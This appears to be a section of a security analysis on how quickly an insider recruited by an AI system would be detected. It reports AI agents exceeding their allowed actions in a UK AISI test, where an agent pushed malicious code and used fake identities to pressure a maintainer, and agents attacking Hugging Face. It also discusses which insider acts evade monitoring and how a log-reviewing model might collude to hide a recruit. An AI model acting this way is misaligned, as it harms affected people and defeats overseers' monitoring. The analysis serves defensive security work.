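There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system recruiting an insider for its own ends, so there is no direct evidence for or against Premise 4, the forecast that such a recruit would be detected quickly. The best indirect evidence comes from incidents that resemble AI recruitment and from insiders who worked for human handlers.

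### The nearest evidence of AI recruitment

The closest incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI was testing AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task on its own, with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

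In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Maintainers are a kind of insider because they are authorized to change software that other people rely on.

The maintainer refused the code after an outsider warned him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the outsider as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. One fake account argued with Demir, and a second claimed to have reviewed the code independently. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment.

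AISI discovered the activity separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone at AISI noticed. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* reports that the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours. AISI says that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the test could have caught it sooner. AISI then searched its records of earlier tests, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

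This was not quite recruitment, because the agent was pursuing a task its testers had set and tried to trick the maintainer instead of enlisting him. AISI also cannot say how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional test.

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how well an AI recruiter might do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, people chatted for about ten minutes and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI model by 21.3 pence.

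About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the experiments on political attitudes, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 points after five to ten months. To get months of secret work from someone, an AI system would probably have to keep persuading or paying him, which would create more records. Giving up a few pence is also very different from committing a crime against an employer, and the participants were strangers who had volunteered for a survey.

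Foreign states already recruit people online and pay them for individual tasks. Dylan Earl, a British man in contact with Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram, organised an arson attack on a London warehouse in March 2024. Police arrested him the next month. His case is little guide to how long a covert insider could go unnoticed, because a fire attracts attention immediately. Korbein Schultz, the Army analyst who sold documents to an online contact, is a better comparison because his buyer kept quiet. He was not caught for 21 months.

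### What changes when the handler is a program

Robert Hanssen and Jonathan Toebbe were both discovered through someone on the side meant to receive their secrets. An AI system that recruits an insider has no officers who might defect and no embassy phones for the FBI to tap.

An AI recruiter may not need couriers or local organisers, whom agents can follow, arrest and question. The Justice Department, for example, has charged two Chinese nationals, one of whom arrived on a tourist visa in April 2025, with running and carrying out secret work in the United States for China's Ministry of State Security.

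Companies benefit from such sources too. RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo* describes US charges that two former Twitter employees spied for Saudi Arabia. Twitter confronted one of them, Ali Alzabarah, at the end of 2015, after he obtained data from more than 6,000 accounts. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. If that report is right, Twitter's own records helped to confirm the warning. An insider working for an AI program might never have prompted one.

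This advantage applies fully only to an AI system acting for its own ends. It disappears if a government or criminal group directs the system, because the staff of either can still defect or talk.

An AI handler also creates records that a human one does not. It has to run on somebody's computers, so the company that hosts it may have a record of the conversations, and a cloud provider will usually know which account rented the machines. A payment firm may have a record of the transfers.

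Chatbot records already serve as evidence against people. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a hidden recorder in one of the company's conference rooms. According to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), he allegedly used AI chatbots to help build and conceal it. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. Security staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television, and the published accounts do not credit the chatbot records with raising the alarm.

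AI developers might get the first warning if they monitor their own systems closely. After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real incident that September, it flagged a model's unauthorised internet connection within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

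However, a conversation that slowly draws an employee into breaking the rules would look much more like ordinary use than a breach of a network boundary does, because a breach is a clear technical event. OpenAI's figures do not cover such conversations. The replay also tested the system on an incident its designers already knew about. The records are as useless for early detection as Hanssen's search logs were if whoever runs the computers does not check them.

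### Many recruits at once

A human case officer can handle only a few sources, but an AI system could talk to hundreds of people at once. Each extra approach raises the risk of exposure. If a system approaches 50 employees and each has an independent one in 20 chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

Successful recruits add risk in the same way. Suppose that a lone recruit faces a constant risk of discovery and lasts 20 months on average. If ten such people work at once, investigators will find the first after an average of two months. What happens next depends on the links between them:

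- If the first case leads investigators to the handler's account and then to everyone it spoke to, all ten recruits last about two months on average.
- If it leads nowhere, the other nine can each expect another 20 months.

Exposing one spy can reveal others, as it did with John Walker. In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions and account details in public, and later agents found and used them. Investigators could use shared accounts like these to connect separate recruits.

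Recruiting more people shortens the time until defenders learn that an AI system is recruiting at all. It shortens the time each recruit goes unnoticed only if defenders can then find the rest, and a recruit cannot know how many others there are.

### Four kinds of act and how long each might stay hidden

How long a recruit goes unnoticed probably depends more on what the AI system asks for than on how it found the recruit. The ranges below come from the earlier cases, in nearly all of which the insider had a human handler or no handler. The dates for Aurelio Perez-Lugones, Xuechen Li and Anthony Levandowski are based on allegations.

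| Act | Signal for defenders | Time undetected in earlier cases | Reasoned range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | The published material | Rahman's last leak about 1 day, Perez-Lugones at most 3 days, Winner 21 days, Schulte 321 days, Teixeira 14 months | 1 day to 14 months |
| Bulk copying | A jump in file transfers | Zhang about 2 days, Li 17 days, Snowden 328 days, Levandowski 390 days | 2 days to 13 months |
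| Slow covert reporting | Often only routine access | Thompson under 2 months, Ding 19 months, Lemma about 20 months, Delisle up to 4½ years, Peyman Kia about 6 years | 2 months to 6 years |
| Granting access or swaying a decision | A changed permission, or nothing | Too few dated cases | None |

When material is leaked publicly, how long the leaker goes unnoticed depends almost entirely on how soon the material's owner sees it. Jack Teixeira's posts stayed in a small group for more than a year. An AI system that sent documents straight to a newspaper would probably expose its source within weeks.

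Bulk copying is the easiest activity for monitoring software to detect, but Edward Snowden and Levandowski both went unsuspected for most of a year or longer. The lower end of the range also depends heavily on the resignations of Zhang and Li, a warning sign that would be missing if an AI-recruited employee had no plans to leave.

Premise 4 looks weakest for slow covert reporting. The range starts at two months because Mariam Thompson's reading changed abruptly, and an insider who asks for nothing outside his job could last much longer. Linwei Ding, Abraham Lemma and Schultz, all active since 2021, lasted about 19 to 21 months before detection or arrest, so one to two years is a reasonable central guess for a fairly careful insider on a monitored network. Counting undiscovered spies would raise that guess, and counting insiders whom employers quietly dismissed would lower it.

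An AI handler might move a recruit towards either end of that range. Cases like Peyman Kia's could last even longer if there were no defector or allied service to give a warning. But if the AI's developer reads the transcripts, the recruit might be caught within a week. No past case shows which effect is larger.

The last kind of act takes no information out of the organisation, so data-loss monitoring won't detect it. An employee might approve code, give an account more permissions than it needs or argue for a particular decision. Systems usually record changes to code and permissions, and a reviewer can check whether anyone properly requested them. Demir could inspect the malicious code because the project was public, and fewer people would have been able to do so inside a company.

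Advice leaves no comparable entry in an audit log, as in the case of Manuel Rocha, the former ambassador who worked for Cuba. If an AI system persuaded an executive to delay a safety test, he would look like someone who had changed his mind, and he might not know that he was serving anyone else's purpose.

The few relevant cases are too different to support a range of detection times. Rocha spied for more than 20 years, mostly before modern monitoring, and the maintainer never approved the malicious code. The alleged recorder at OpenAI partly belongs with these cases because it gave access to meetings without anyone having to move a file. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the employee had planted it "a few days earlier" and that someone found it by looking behind a television.

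Quick detection may also matter less for these acts. A recruit's only task might be to grant an AI system access, and finding him a week later would not undo what the system did in the meantime.

### Insider monitoring at AI developers

AI developers are an obvious place for such a recruit to work because they hold the models and the systems that monitor them. Apart from Google's account of the Ding case, most of the public detail concerns OpenAI.

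According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*, which cites the Financial Times, by July 2025 OpenAI had restricted staff to projects for which they had clearance, a practice it calls "information tenting", and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. These measures reduce what one recruit can reach and would shorten the list of suspects after a theft.

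Former employees are more critical of OpenAI's security. In *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people say that staff had warned about wide internal access since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anyone who could open the company's code could see technical details of many projects. One person said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

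OpenAI also uses AI to trace leaks. When an article about its internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and e-mail. The system then suggests which files contained the information and who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal*. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Because the search begins after the article is published, it could shorten only the time needed to identify the leaker.

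In the recorder case, too, staff found the device first, and OpenAI then used its models to work out where it came from and who had planted it. Camera footage placed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Nobody has publicly said that those queries raised an alert at the time. Agents arrested him nine days after staff found the recorder.

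None of these accounts gives the number of insiders caught, the false-alarm rate or the usual time to detection. They show that OpenAI can investigate quickly once it has a lead.

### Language models that review activity logs

Language models might turn more of these investigations into proactive alerts by reading logs the way an analyst does. A model can compare an employee's file access, e-mails and login times and write down why they look suspicious. Researchers tested this idea in 2025 and 2026, almost entirely on simulated data. The most common test set is CERT, a collection of invented office logs with scripted insider incidents.

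*DMFI* (2025) reports that a language model trained further on activity logs detected 93% to 94% of the misuse in two versions of the CERT data, with false-positive rates of 0.9% and 1.1%. Those false-positive rates are still about ten times the rate in the earlier example of a million users, where fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged was a spy.

A low false-alarm rate means little if the system also misses the insiders. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6.3 on CERT by requiring several kinds of evidence. A different method, which the paper used for comparison, produced only 0.4 a day but detected almost nobody. (The paper calls CERT real company data, which it is not.)

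Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two language models 381 ordinary logs and four from insiders. Both found all four, but one wrongly flagged slightly more than 10% of the ordinary logs, or roughly 40. An analyst using that model would have had to examine about ten ordinary logs for each one from an insider, and insiders are far rarer in most workplaces than they were in this test.

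In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) built a harder simulation of 51 days at an invented company, with clues spread over several days and several kinds of record. Ten language models reviewed it, and all found both of the insiders counted in the main results. On records from before any misuse began, the best models wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees, and the worst flagged 39.

The simulation also included an employee called Chris, whose account the malicious insider had taken over after a phone call. Eight of the ten models linked the call to the strange login that followed, but still named Chris as a suspect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because his normal work had continued from his usual device at the same time. This error matters for AI recruitment because some of the people involved may have been deceived. Accusing a victim could also discourage others from reporting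 an approach.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that the main detector's score partly measured who someone was rather than what he did. The detectors in this study learn to predict the text of a normal day's log, and a day's score measures how badly the model predicts it. Given one misuse day and one normal day from the same insider, the main detector scored the misuse day higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 85% when Angdembay counted only the predictions about behaviour and left out profile details such as the employee's place in the organisation and simulated personality.

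Explanations of the alerts were fragile too. Researchers can try to explain an alert by removing patterns inside the model that are more active on misuse days and comparing the effect with that of a similar edit. In 33 of 34 runs, a modest change in how Angdembay defined "similar" eliminated at least 58% of the difference between the two effects or reversed it. Analysts should therefore be careful with explanations of why the software flagged a colleague.

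Detection may also be easier on simulated logs than in practice. Flynt notes that existing detectors average 0.99 on CERT, where 1 is perfect, but 0.83 on a newer simulated set with more types of attack. None of these studies measured how long a real insider went undetected. An employee who passes on only what he reads for his job would still be hard for any of these systems to detect.

### If the reviewing system is untrustworthy

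A language model that reviews logs could also fail to report suspicious activity, either through error, because someone had tampered with it, or because it was working with the system that recruited the insider. In each case the analyst would see an empty queue, just as they would if there were no spies.

There appears to be no public case of a reviewing model protecting an insider. The nearest evidence comes from AISI's tests, in which agents reused each other's accounts and instructions. This shows that separate agents can cooperate on the same task, but not that a model with a different job would hide another model's activity.

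But Hanssen and Nathan Laatsch both betrayed their employers while in jobs meant to help catch spies. In both cases, the decisive information came from outside the monitoring system. An organisation that relies on AI review needs similar outside sources, such as colleagues who know where to report an odd request, and AI companies and payment firms that will pass on a warning.

Security staff can also test the AI reviewer by planting invented cases in the logs. Suppose the model fails to report one real case in ten. If staff plant 30 cases, it has about a 96% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9^30). This would detect a generally unreliable reviewer, but would be much less useful against one that failed only for a particular person. People therefore still need to read a random sample of the logs the model passed as normal, using a copy it cannot alter.

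If the reviewing model did shield a recruit, how long he went unnoticed would depend entirely on the other checks in place. An organisation that had dismissed its human analysts because the model seemed to work would take longer to find him than one that had never installed it.
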